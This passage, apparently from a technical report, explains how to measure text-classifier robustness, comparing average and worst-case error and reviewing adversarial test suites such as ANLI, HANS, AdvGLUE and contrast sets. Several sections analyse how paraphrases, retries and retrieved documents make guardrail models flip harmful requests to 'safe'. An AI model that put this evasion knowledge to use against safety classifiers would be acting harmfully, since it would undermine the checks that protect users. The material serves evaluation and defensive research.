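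More recently, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed how far the average and the strict score can differ. The study used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 language models on them. It discarded paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original or that failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. The table shows accuracy for some of the models on about 400 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

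| Model | Average over wordings | Correct on every wording | Correct on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 49.9% | 31.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 38.6% | 16.9% | 63.0% |

GPT-4.1's score drops by 15 points when it has to answer every wording of a question correctly, and Qwen-3 4B's drops by more than half. GPT-3.5 scores slightly higher than Qwen-3 8B on average and slightly lower on this stricter measure, but differences of one or two points mean little with so few questions.

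Some of the gap may come from faulty paraphrases, since a single bad one is enough to fail a question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two wordings asked the same thing. However, Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks.

Errors can also cancel out in an average. A smaller model, Qwen-3 1.7B, answered 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. Its accuracy was also 16.9% when the researchers scored each question by the model's most common result across all wordings. But about a third of the questions it had first answered correctly were now scored as wrong, offset by an equal number that changed from wrong to right.

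Guardrail models can change their verdicts much more often in one direction than the other. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six models on paraphrased chatbot replies and counted a reply as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed the model's verdict. Fewer than 1% of the replies that a model had confidently rated safe flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the model.

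An attacker wants flips from unsafe to safe, but these rates are uncertain. Several are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests few replies were in the unsafe group. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so it may have made some replies milder.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the models to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target often produced the fewest flips, partly by pushing scores towards "safe", but accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by about one point. A more cautious target left more flips but raised accuracy by about 2.5 points.

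### Attacks that search for errors

A developer chooses a fixed list of transforms before seeing any predictions and applies the same list to every classifier. An automated attack instead queries the classifier after each change it tries, and continues until it finds a version that causes an error or runs out of options. The example counts as a failure if the search finds even one such version within the limits on how far the meaning may change.

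Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software library for testing text classifiers, divide such an attack into four components:

- The goal defines what counts as success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- The constraints rule out unacceptable changes, for example those that break the grammar or move too far from the original meaning.
- The transformation proposes possible changes, such as synonyms or misspellings.
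- The search method decides which proposals to try on the classifier and which to keep.

The library also offers ordinary augmentation, which applies the transformations and constraints without searching for errors. The same kinds of synonym swaps can therefore be used to estimate either average error or approximate worst-case error, depending on whether the software uses the classifier's answers to choose them.

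A search gives only an approximate worst case because it can miss errors that a better search might find. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that one text classifier's accuracy fell from 76.8% on unaltered text to 44.3%, 27.6% or 5.8%, depending on which of three searches was used. The strongest search changed about 60% more words than the other two and used more queries, so part of its advantage came from looser limits and greater effort. A worst-case score therefore needs a description of the search and its limits, just as an augmented score needs a list of transforms.

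Training a classifier against one attack doesn't necessarily protect it against another. In an experiment by Morris and colleagues, a classifier of short film reviews was right about 77.3% of unaltered texts, 23.5% under an attack that changes letters, and 2.2% under one that swaps in synonyms. Training against the letter attack raised accuracy to 44.7% under that attack, but only to 13.4% under the synonym attack.

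Image classifiers show the largest differences between average and worst case. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same classifiers with random noise and with searches for the most damaging small change to each image. A classifier of small photographs with ordinary training kept the correct label for 97.64% of images under weak random noise, but 0.0% under a search. Training on random noise raised these figures to 99.12% and 0.05%.

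The figures for random noise count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the noise, while the figures for the search count all images. Multiplying the noise figures by accuracy on unaltered images puts them on roughly the same basis:

| Training | Unaltered | Weak noise | Noise four times as strong | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 93% | 45% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94% | 93% | 66% | 0.05% |
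| With searched changes | 84% | 84% | 80% | 49% |

Zhang and colleagues found that training on changes found by a search gave some of the best protection against random noise, but only on images that the classifier already gets right without noise. Over all images, this training lowers accuracy under weak noise by about nine points. It is the best of the three training methods under strong noise and the only one that withstands the search at all. The best choice of model therefore depends on whether a developer expects only weak noise or an attacker.

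Defences that score well against a fixed attack have often done worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### Whether the errors are realistic

Worst-case search can find errors on inputs that nobody would send. Human raters judged that many of TextFooler's synonym swaps changed the meaning of the text. The problem can be worse for tabular data, where many combinations of values are impossible.

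*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that detects attacks on computer networks. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 unaltered records. A search designed for images changed 81.8% of its predictions, but mostly by producing unrealistic records. Columns that recorded the state of a connection, where only 0 and 1 are valid, contained numbers as high as 247,739. When the researchers discounted unrealistic records, the 81.8% fell to 0.12%.

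The usual response is to restrict the search to valid values. When the researchers corrected the same search's output to contain only valid values, it changed 42.9% of predictions, and none of the changes to the inputs was large enough to be discounted. Another method, which took the table's structure into account from the start, changed 89.2%, so most of the classifier's predictions could change without any invalid values.

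Some of these records may still be unrealistic. The distance limit allows a record to switch to any other valid protocol and connection state, even if the two never occur together or the altered connection would no longer work as an attack. Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies between columns to future work.

They also combined the results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is more robust. With the restricted searches, the classifier scored 65 when they averaged over all the methods and 13 when they used only the most effective ones. The average includes a method that never found an error, and adding more weak attacks would raise the score further. With the unrestricted searches, the scores were 83 and 73, because the researchers discounted most of the errors. A tester who used only those searches would have wrongly concluded that the classifier was robust.

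### Choosing between the measures

The choice between average and worst-case error depends on whether the changes to the input are accidental or meant to cause errors. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general from adversarial robustness on this basis.

Average error is the appropriate measure when users' mistakes are random. A customer who misspells "kettle" doesn't choose the misspelling that the filter is most likely to misclassify, so the shop needs to know how often typical misspellings cause errors. Worst-transform accuracy is useful when the same transform affects every message from some users. For example, a customer who dictates every message gets little benefit from the filter's good results on typed ones.

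Worst-case error is the right measure when an opponent can retry. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, an opponent succeeds 27% of the time within three tries and 57% within eight. A limit on the number of tries therefore affects the risk as much as the classifier's error rate does, and a test can imitate that limit by allowing the same number of attempts per seed.

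For a guardrail model, this reasoning applies mainly to misses. People with harmless requests don't search for wording the model will block, so an average FPR describes their experience better than a worst-case FPR. A developer could report worst-case FNR and average FPR separately instead of combining both types of error in an average or worst-case F1.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against the worst case as overly conservative and proposes a compromise, which is to tolerate a small proportion of changes that cause errors. In the example with eight transforms and independent errors, 81% of the seeds pass at least seven, although only 43% pass all eight. Counting the seeds that pass at least seven shows whether failures are concentrated in particular seeds, and one faulty transform or wrong label can't fail a seed on its own. This measure gives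 little reassurance against an opponent, who needs only one version that causes an error.

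## Adversarial NLI and similar test suites

A developer chooses the transforms behind augmented F1 in advance. People can also look for a classifier's mistakes themselves, or write examples that target a suspected weakness. Researchers have often done this for natural language inference (NLI), in which a model compares a premise with a hypothesis. Some of the resulting test suites have better-checked labels than augmented tests, but their scores are also easy to misread.

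### Collecting Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid online workers to fool a model, an approach known as adversarial collection. Their dataset, ANLI, came from three rounds of this procedure:

1. A writer sees a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label such as "contradiction".
2. The writer makes up a hypothesis that fits the label.
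3. The current model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it predicted another label, the writer suggests why.
4. Two other people check each apparent error, and a third breaks any tie. A pair can enter the test set only if at least two of them agree with the writer.
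5. The researchers train a stronger model on a larger dataset that includes the new examples, then start the next round.

One passage describes the industrialist Eduard Schulte as among the first people to warn the Allies about the Holocaust. A writer who needed a contradiction claimed that Schulte was the only person to warn them. The model predicted "neutral", but both checkers agreed with the writer that the claim contradicted the passage.

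| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| New training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Hypotheses that caused a confirmed error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

SNLI and MultiNLI are large standard NLI datasets, FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and RoBERTa is a stronger model of the same type as BERT. In the last two rounds, the team trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random each turn so that writers couldn't exploit weaknesses specific to one copy. The third round also added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell again, to 6.9%.

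### The original scores

The table shows accuracy on each round's test set and on MultiNLI. "Standard data" means SNLI and MultiNLI, plus FEVER in every row but the first. Random guessing would score 33%, because the ANLI test sets have almost equal numbers of each label.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard data (attacked in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
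| RoBERTa, standard data and round 1 (attacked in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, standard data and rounds 1–2 (attacked in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| BERT, standard data and all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet, standard data and all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa, standard data and all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

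BERT scores zero in round 1 by construction, since the test contains only pairs that this model got wrong. The attacked RoBERTa models score above zero on their own rounds because each test combines the errors of several copies of the model.

These scores don't estimate how often a model makes mistakes on any natural set of inputs. If f₀ is the attacked model and f is the model under test, accuracy on a round's test set estimates

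Pr[f(x) = y, given that f₀(x) ≠ y],

where the pairs (x, y) are those that the writers produced and the checkers confirmed. In round 3, only 8.6% of the hypotheses caused a confirmed error, yet the attacked RoBERTa is wrong on about 80% of the test. The test is so much harder because it leaves out everything that the attacked models got right.

The scores are also seven years old. They show how models from 2019 performed on ANLI and can't be used to predict how a current language model would perform.

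### Templates that break a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) starts from a suspected shortcut instead of a model's errors. A classifier can do well on MultiNLI by predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In the training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it.

The HANS test set contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The templates target the shortcut of assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words, along with two narrower versions of that shortcut. Half of the templates produce pairs on which the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although both use the same words.

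Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, and BERT misclassified every pair with swapped subject and object. Online workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, averaging 76% accuracy on it, but they did equally well whether the shortcut was right or wrong. The gap in the models' accuracy is therefore good evidence that they were using the shortcut.

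### Rules based on a model's errors

The NLI stress tests are closer to an ordinary augmentation pipeline. For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues studied a sample of errors by one of the best NLI models of the time, then wrote programs to generate examples of six kinds of difficulty. One of the six tests is built by swapping or replacing letters in a word of the hypothesis, so it is effectively an augmented test set.

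Another test adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, as in "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The added words are always true, so the label stays the same, but the hypothesis now has less in common with the premise. This addition lowered the accuracy of the model the researchers had studied from 74.2% to 47.2%. Adding "and false is not true" instead lowered it to 39.5%.

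The researchers had expected the word "not" to make models predict contradiction, because it often appears in contradictions in the training data. Instead, models wrongly predicted "neutral" more often, which suggests that the reduced word overlap caused more errors than the negation did. A developer who saw only a low score on the "negation" test would probably have misidentified the model's weakness.

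### Expert edits that change the label

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a dataset's creators edit some of its test examples by hand, making small changes that usually change the label. For example, a dataset about debates includes the statement that school uniforms emphasize the class divisions they are supposed to remove. This argues against the claim that pupils should wear uniforms. If an editor changes the claim to "schools should ban uniforms", the statement supports it.

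A contrast set consists of an original example and its edited versions. The editors don't look at a model's predictions while editing, so the edits don't target any one model's errors. Most edits took one to three minutes, and the researchers estimate that 1,000 examples take about a week of work.

The contrast sets paper reports "contrast consistency", the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. This is the same as the previous section's all-transform accuracy, except that the right answer usually changes within a set, so a model that ignores the edits gets most sets wrong.

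| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Arguments for or against a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Statements about pairs of images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Team members who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits hadn't made the task noticeably harder for people. But on a reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell by about seven points. Some of the models' losses there may therefore come from harder or noisier questions.

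### Automated attacks with human filtering

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a benchmark covering five tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. They used automated searches to attack BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models with changes such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", then had people check the results.

A program first discarded attacks that failed on any of the three targets, along with word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. They also added some examples from other sources, including ANLI, without this filtering.

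The filters rejected about 90% of the successful attacks, but this figure is not a label-error rate, even though the paper's abstract attributes the rejections to altered meaning or to examples that misled people. In the paper's detailed breakdown, between 60% and 80% of the examples failed the automatic filters, mostly before anyone had judged their labels. People then rejected roughly half or more of the rest, because they disagreed with each other or agreed on a different label, and that is still a high rejection rate.

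The attacks also differed in quality. On MultiNLI, the filters rejected 97.6% of the examples from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, and 87.1% of those from TextBugger, which mainly adds typos. DeBERTa scored highest of the models tested on the finished benchmark, but its average was 60.9, compared with 92.7 on GLUE. ELECTRA's average fell from 93.2 to 41.7.

### Comparison with augmented F1

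| Test | Source of the change | Label check | Role of a target model | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented F1 | A program with chosen transforms | Usually none | None | Average performance on those transforms |
| ANLI | Paid writers | Two or three people per test example | Writers attack it | Performance where earlier models failed |
| HANS | Researchers' templates | Built into each template | None | Reliance on particular shortcuts |
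| NLI stress tests | Researchers' rules | People check samples from several tests | Its errors suggest the rules | Performance on one difficulty at a time |
| Contrast sets | Experts on the dataset | Experts, with some retesting | None | Whether answers change when they should |
| AdvGLUE | Mostly automated searches | Five people per searched example | Searches attack three targets | Performance on attacks that survived filtering |

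In sampled checks of the stress tests, people agreed with 85% to 91% of the labels, depending on the test. That is close to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI examples, but if the disagreements reflect wrong labels, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

These suites mostly report accuracy, often on data with equal numbers of each label, so their scores aren't directly comparable with an F1 computed for one class. An accuracy of 50% is well above chance on ANLI, which has three labels, but no better than chance on HANS, which has two. McCoy and colleagues report accuracy separately for each correct label, which exposes a model that always answers "entailment".

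Not every test in these suites is balanced. All the examples in the antonym stress test, for instance, are contradictions.

AdvGLUE reports both accuracy and F1 for one of its tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and a different model ranks first on each. A version of RoBERTa with robustness training had the highest accuracy, 64.2%, but an F1 of only 44.3%. T5 had the highest F1, 55.7%, and a slightly lower accuracy of 63.0%.

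### Unfairness to the attacked model

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a collection of model errors is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can score well on such a collection by making fewer errors than the model whose errors were collected, or just by making different ones.

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 difficult messages and uses the 100 that its old filter gets wrong as the test. One new filter gets 100 of the original 1,000 wrong, including 50 of the test messages, so it scores 50%. Another gets 200 wrong, but only 20 of those are in the test, so it scores 80%. The second filter scores higher even though it makes twice as many mistakes on the full 1,000 messages.

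The ANLI results contain a real case of this. RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on MultiNLI, but the version attacked in round 3 scored 20.4% on that round's test set, while a BERT model also trained on the first two rounds but not the third scored 33.4%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses specific to RoBERTa.

The stress tests may have the same problem, even though they are based on an analysis of a model's errors rather than on attacks against it. That model was the most accurate of six on MultiNLI but the least accurate on four of the resulting tests: word overlap, negation, numerical reasoning and spelling.

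Phang, Chen and colleagues studied the effect more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used adversarial filtering, which removes the examples in an existing test set that one model, the "adversary", classifies easily. They filtered four datasets with 18 adversaries and tested 18 models on the remaining examples.

Filtering the test set with a stronger adversary made it harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. When a model and its adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

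Some of this instability is probably noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can change the ranking. But noise doesn't explain why models consistently did worse when related models were used for the filtering.

The evidence is thinner for human-written examples. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa, the model attacked in rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. However, they had only two attacked models across ANLI and a similar question-answering dataset, and they drew no firm conclusion. AdvGLUE also provides a counterexample, since ELECTRA scored lower on it than RoBERTa did, although the searches had attacked RoBERTa and not ELECTRA.

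The target model can also affect which skills a test covers. Bowman and Dahl warn that collecting only the examples a model gets wrong leaves out skills it already has, even if the task requires them. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist tagged the kinds of reasoning needed for 3,200 ANLI pairs. Reasoning about numbers was needed for 40.8% of the pairs from round 1 but only 20.3% from round 3. Training on the earlier rounds may have made the model harder to fool with numbers, but the proportion of passages containing numbers also fell, from 72% to 42%.

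### Difficulty that fades

A test built from one model's errors gets easier as models improve. In 2019, a RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI already scored 47.6% on the round 1 test, where the BERT model that the test was built to fool had scored zero. Williams and colleagues cite a 2020 result in which GPT-3 was still not much above chance on ANLI. By 2021, Phang and colleagues found that the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance on rounds 2 and 3 without training on ANLI.

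Nie and colleagues expected this and planned to collect another round when needed. That keeps the test hard, but scores from different rounds aren't comparable, whereas scores on a fixed augmented test are. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% on one round to 45% on the next hasn't become less robust.

### Disputed and outdated labels

Adversarial collection also selects for labelling mistakes. If a writer chooses the wrong label and the model predicts the right one, the model appears to have made an error. Suppose writers mislabel 3% of their hypotheses and the model labels all of these correctly. If the model mislabels 10% of the other hypotheses, about a quarter of its apparent errors are the writers' mistakes. If it mislabels only 1%, the share rises to about three quarters.

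Checking apparent model errors becomes more important as models improve. Checkers failed to confirm 38% of these errors in round 1 of ANLI and about half in rounds 2 and 3, which used stronger models. Stronger models may not be the only reason for the increase, since the later hypotheses may also have been harder for people to judge.

Few clear mistakes seem to have survived the checks. The linguist in Williams and colleagues' study disagreed with the final label on 3.3% of the pairs from round 1, 2.5% from round 2 and 2.2% from round 3. These are one expert's judgments. Errors at this rate would matter little while models score around 50%, but much more when comparing models that score above 95%.

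Other pairs have more than one reasonable label. In one ANLI passage, a man taking a survey gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The hypothesis says he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers labeled the pair a contradiction, since "some" usually suggests "not all" in conversation. The model predicted entailment, which is right in strict logic, because giving all of something includes giving some of it.

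Labels can also go out of date. Another passage describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders* and the 1978 film of the same name that it remakes. The hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old is labelled "entailment". The ages were correct in 2019, when the writer worked them out, but a model that correctly uses the current date would now be marked wrong. Williams and colleagues point out a similar problem with a pair about the age of a television film.

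Filtering examples with a model can also raise the share with disputed labels. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger adversary models left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a single correct answer doesn't show which.

### Training on the same writers and templates

These suites can become circular in the same way as an augmented test. ANLI includes training data, and many of the same people wrote the training and test examples. To check for this circularity, Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set. They describe the difference between scores on these writers' examples and scores on the full test as negligible, but their results suggest a modest effect.

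| Model | Trained on ANLI | Full ANLI test | Reserved writers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| RoBERTa | No | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| BERT | Yes | 49.3% | 44.2% |
| XLNet | Yes | 55.1% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Models that hadn't trained on ANLI did equally well on both sets, so the reserved writers' examples don't seem to be harder. Models that had trained on it scored three to five points lower on the reserved writers' examples, most likely because they had learned some of the other writers' habits.

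A model can also guess some of the answers from the wording of the hypotheses. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on all the data but showed it only the hypotheses, which should make the task impossible. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, only about two points below the model that also saw the premises. The researchers take this result as a sign of how difficult the test is, but it also means that a model can score well above chance on these rounds without comparing the two sentences.

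HANS shows more directly that models can do well on a test after training on its patterns. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates and added them to MultiNLI, making the training set about 8% larger. BERT and two of the other three models then did very well on HANS. The remaining model ignores word order, so it couldn't learn some of the distinctions.

The models might have memorized the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT did well on some of the unfamiliar templates, including sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But it got every pair wrong for a template that produces pairs like "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", where the first sentence entails the second. The training data still contained passive sentences with the opposite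 label, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to reject every pair with a passive premise.

Training on the templates also improved BERT's accuracy on another group's sentences, which compare people or animals and use different vocabulary. The improvement was dramatic on the short sentences and modest on the long ones.

Naik and colleagues found a narrower effect. Training a simple neural network on examples ending in "and false is not true" taught it to ignore that phrase, but not irrelevant additions in general. Its accuracy on new examples with that ending rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. When they changed the ending to "green is not red", its accuracy was 49.0%.

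### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of training into a way to study the tests themselves. They took a model that did badly on a difficult test, trained it a little further on a small number of similar examples, and measured its accuracy on both the difficult test and ordinary data. They distinguish three outcomes:

- If the model now does well on both, its original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
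- If neither score changes, the model may have a more basic weakness.
- If the score on ordinary data falls, the two datasets may conflict in some way, for example because the difficult test has regularities of its own that the model has learned.

They tried this on five of the NLI stress tests and on Adversarial SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with a distracting sentence added to each passage. The table shows results for one model on each test.

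| Test | Examples used | Lost performance recovered | Score on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | 100 | Over 90% | Stayed high |
| Spelling, length mismatch | Several amounts | Little | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | 100 | All | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 400 | Over 60% | Fell |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, too few to teach a model much about language. Its earlier failure on word overlap and negation is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't understand the sentences. It probably failed because it had never seen a sentence end with "and true is true".

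The quick recovery isn't evidence of general robustness either. The experiment with "green is not red" suggests that a model can learn to ignore a specific phrase and still fail when the phrase changes. Liu and colleagues didn't test for this, so their first outcome could mean either that the model has filled a real gap in its training or that it has memorized the test's pattern.

A model may need to learn very little to do well on the numerical test. Liu and colleagues doubted that a hundred examples or fewer could teach arithmetic, and they found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the test correctly. The program that generated the test used phrases such as "more than" and "less than" in predictable ways. In Adversarial SQuAD, the distracting sentence always comes last, so a model can improve its score by ignoring the end of the passage.

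Failure to recover is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues interpret the spelling result as a weakness of the models, and it persisted when they gave one model access to individual letters. But the translation systems of Belinkov and Bisk recovered most of their lost performance on keyboard typos after training on text full of them. The small sample in Liu and colleagues' test may not have been enough, because misspellings take many forms, unlike the fixed phrase "and true is true".

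Later studies found similar trade-offs. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a RoBERTa model trained on 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables improved on the altered tests but got worse on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) deliberately uses difficult test sets as training material for question answering. This may produce a better model, but the developer then needs a different test to check whether it did.

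Training on ANLI helped with some tests built by other researchers. Nie and colleagues found that adding it to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on the numerical stress test from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on the antonym test from about 82% to 86%. Accuracy on the spelling, negation and word overlap tests hardly changed. They tuned every model on a development portion of each stress test, so these scores don't measure performance on an entirely unfamiliar test. The comparison model was tuned in the same way, so the gain on the numerical test still came from adding ANLI.

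## Designing and reading a more informative score

People need days or weeks to build contrast sets and adversarial suites, while an augmentation pipeline can produce a test in seconds. This speed gives augmented F1 a strong advantage for one use.

### Regression testing

A regression test is a saved test that developers rerun after every change to a program to check that nothing has stopped working. It can safely share transforms with the training data, because the shop already knows that its filter can handle swapped letters and only wants to know whether the latest version still can. If F1 on swapped letters falls from 0.93 to 0.80 after an update, the update has probably broken something.

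*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought this practice from software engineering to language software with a method and tool called CheckList. Its tests include invariance tests, which alter an input, for example by adding typos, and expect the same answer. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList gives a separate failure rate for each test, so the study is better evidence for organised testing than for a pooled score. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies similar testing to language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt.

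Oblakov and colleagues' work on HiveTraceGuard-Pro shows both the value of such tests and the danger of pooling them. When they rescored the finished model on their three development sets with the same software, all 18 summary scores matched the earlier ones to ten decimal places, so rerunning the test added no noise. In one earlier experiment, they stopped altering chatbot replies in the training data and altered only requests. Results on benign requests got worse for seven of the eight test transforms, and the model caught no more of the altered harmful requests. But in the last round before release, the pooled score, augmented F1, rose from 0.849 to 0.852 even though the FNR on keyboard-layout requests doubled.

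An augmented F1 of 0.85 can support the claim that this version of the classifier, at this threshold, scores about 0.85 against the inherited labels on new seeds drawn the same way and altered by the same pipeline. This holds only if the developers neither trained on the test seeds nor tuned against them. "The model is robust to typos" is a much broader claim and needs more evidence.

### Error rates before and after

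An augmented F1 doesn't show how many of the errors were there before the transform. To find out, a developer can run the classifier on each seed as well as on its altered versions and report both error rates. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the comparison looks like this:

| | Seeds | Altered versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 0.041 | 0.123 | +0.082 |
| FPR | 0.053 | 0.139 | +0.086 |
| F1 | 0.946 | 0.852 | −0.094 |

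The transforms tripled the rate of misses and multiplied the rate of false alarms by 2.6.

These are net changes, and a transform can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Match each altered example with its seed, and let w be the share of pairs in which the classifier goes from right to wrong and b the share in which it goes from wrong to right. With two classes and an unchanged label,

flip rate = w + b, and rise in error rate = w − b.

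The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the change in the error rate. Among the harmful requests, w − b is 0.082, and b can't exceed 0.041 because the model missed only 4.1% of the seeds. So between 8% and 16% of its verdicts on harmful requests flipped. The same reasoning gives 9% to 19% for benign requests. Narrowing these ranges would require the individual predictions.

A report should also state how it counts flips. Pinneri and Louizos counted every seed with at least one flip, which gives higher figures than counting seed-version pairs. If each of a seed's eight versions has an independent 5% chance of flipping, 5% of the pairs flip, but 34% of the seeds have at least one flip.

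### Consistency without accuracy

A classifier that always gives the same answer has a flip rate of zero. Suppose the shop alters 1,000 messages, 400 of them complaints, and compares three programs:

| Program | Flip rate | FNR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Working filter | 8% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

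Ranked by flip rate, the only useful program comes last.

Some definitions of robustness count useless systems as robust. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for classifiers as the expected probability that small changes leave the output unchanged, so both useless programs would get a perfect score of 1. In *Measuring Robustness for NLP*, Yu, Khan and Xu (2022) define robustness as consistent performance across test sets and concede that a consistently terrible system counts as robust.

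Training can push a real model in this direction. When Pinneri and Louizos tried average-score training, scores drifted so far towards "safe" that some models no longer scored any reply in the "confidently unsafe" range. They call such a model robust "in a trivial sense".

Flip rates are more informative when a developer can also tell which flips were for the worse. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guardrail model's verdict on the question. The study added five Wikipedia extracts to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared five models' verdicts with and without the extracts. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 3% to 24% across the models and averaged 10.9%.

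Computing a flip rate requires no labels, but She and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure accuracy. Because they knew that all the requests were harmful, they could sort the flips by direction, and on average 72% went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It flipped 24% of its verdicts, and 90% of those flips went from right to wrong. By the formula above, its FNR rose by about 0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 19 percentage points. If the same number of flips had been evenly split between the two directions, its FNR wouldn't have changed.

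The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 safe requests from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were from correct to incorrect, so the documents reduced false alarms overall. The models may associate encyclopedic text with safe content. The two flip rates are similar, and only the error rates show that the documents shift verdicts towards "safe", which reduces errors on safe requests but increases them on unsafe ones.

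She and her colleagues also rewrote the guardrails' instructions, telling them to ignore the documents. The flip rate fell for three of the five models, but the share of flips that were for the worse rose for four of the five.

### Ratio scores and Cohen's h

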